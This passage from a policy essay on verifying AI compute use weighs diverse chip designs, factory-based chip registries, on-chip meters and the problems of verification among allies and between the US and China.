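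Varied designs are most useful when several computers check the same job, so Cankaya wants the three or more computers in his audit room to share little code or architecture. If three computers each have an independent 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1%, compared with 10% if they share a design. This protection does not depend on the size of the violation, because a prover would have to fool all three computers.

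Advocates of a standard accelerator can reply that the accelerators need not differ from one another. Cankaya would have small trusted computers compare the results without giving the accelerators the prover's claimed answer. These computers might use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The computers could come from different suppliers even if every accelerator in the room came from Nvidia.

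This is a good reply, but it may not cover a sabotaged accelerator. The prover supplies the model and data for the rerun, and could in principle hide the desired answer in them for a back door in the accelerator to read. Using two makes of accelerator would reduce this risk, but they would need common rounding rules, because otherwise their results could differ even without cheating. Rival states would therefore gain more from chips with different circuits that follow the same arithmetic rules than from identical chips.

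### Fitting a meter to today's chips

In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues warned developers not to "overfit" verification mechanisms to the most common chips at the time. They acknowledged Nvidia's lead but saw chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI as signs that the market was fragmenting. Google has since begun to sell TPUs for use in other companies' data centres, which makes the warning more relevant. New training methods could also change which quantities are worth measuring.

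But waiting for a stable design also has a drawback. O'Gara and colleagues themselves point out that chips without meters are accumulating, and they value mechanisms that operators can add to existing hardware. These mechanisms have to fit the chips operators already own, most of which come from Nvidia.

Engineers can also limit how much of a mechanism depends on one chip. They could build the first counter for Nvidia's tensor cores but use a general format for its signed readings, so that the same software could also read a later counter for TPUs. The warning is therefore a stronger argument against writing Nvidia's technical details into law than against starting with Nvidia's chips.

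### Many designs from a few factories

Concentrated manufacturing provides some of the benefits that people might expect from a common architecture. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design incompatible accelerators, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main chips for all of them. According to Harack and colleagues, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, and only some of those could make the best accelerators.

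A verifier could use these factories to count chips, whatever their architecture:

1. The factory gives each accelerator an identifier and records it in a registry.
2. The registry records each sale and transfer, and eventually the chip's destruction.
3. Inspectors compare the registry with the chips that owners declare.

If the registry listed 20 million H100-equivalents and owners could show inspectors only 19.95 million, the missing 50,000 could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. The verifier would know from the registry how many were still missing, but not what any chip had done. The registry would also affect only a tiny part of the chip industry. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

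Chip architectures could converge while manufacturing becomes less concentrated. This would happen if a Chinese company made chips in China that ran compiled CUDA programs, and counting chips at foreign factories would then be less useful. A common instruction set would not restore the leverage from concentrated manufacturing, which Ansari estimates could weaken by about 2032 or last until about 2036.

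Different designs are also less independent than they look when the same factories make them. Someone with access to TSMC might be able to sabotage both Nvidia's and Google's chips, though probably not with the same change. This is why Cankaya asks for separate supply chains as well as different designs.

### Domestic regulators, allies and rivals

Domestic regulators have the least need for a dominant architecture because they can demand documents from companies, question staff and punish false reports. Ansari considers cloud records, customer identity checks and software that recognises types of work among the best tools for them, and none of these requires a common chip. A meter could still help settle disputes about utilisation. Five leading developers were using 6.1 million H100e in December 2025. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which mainly use Nvidia chips, accounted for about 55% of that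 total, or about 81% together with Google. Anthropic, which also relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium, accounted for the rest.

The EU would find it harder than the United States to persuade the supplier, because Nvidia and Google are American companies. The EU could pass a law requiring developers of large models to use chips with approved meters, but it would have to write rules for several designs or accept that some developers could not comply.

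A dominant architecture could help most with an agreement among allies. The countries that design AI chips, manufacture them, and supply the chipmaking machines and memory are mostly on good terms, and Harack and colleagues think even a small group of them could have great influence. If one maker dominated, these countries could jointly examine a single root of trust and require it in every exported accelerator. Scher and Thiergart write that export controls can concentrate computing in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. The allies would still have to agree on who holds the cryptographic keys. Ansari reports that some countries already see proposals to govern compute as American protectionism.

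One dominant architecture would be much less useful for verification between the United States and China, and might be an obstacle. Neither country would have much reason to trust a meter made by the other's chip companies, such as Nvidia or Huawei. The use of different chip designs also follows the political divide. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. A high worldwide share for Nvidia and Google would be little evidence of compliance in China, where Huawei's share is growing.

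Outsiders don't know how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), an estimate it claims is only within a factor of ten. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated that Chinese AI work needs at least 558,000 H100e. It also reached about 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the total stock is in use at any time. But it considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The gap between those totals is enough for more than 300 clusters of 10,000 H100s.

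A US–China agreement would therefore need a reliable count of chips before a coverage percentage could be useful. It would also need checks that work on both countries' hardware, such as network taps, power sensors and reruns. Shared arithmetic rules would matter more for reruns than a shared architecture, because with those rules each country could use accelerators it had made itself.
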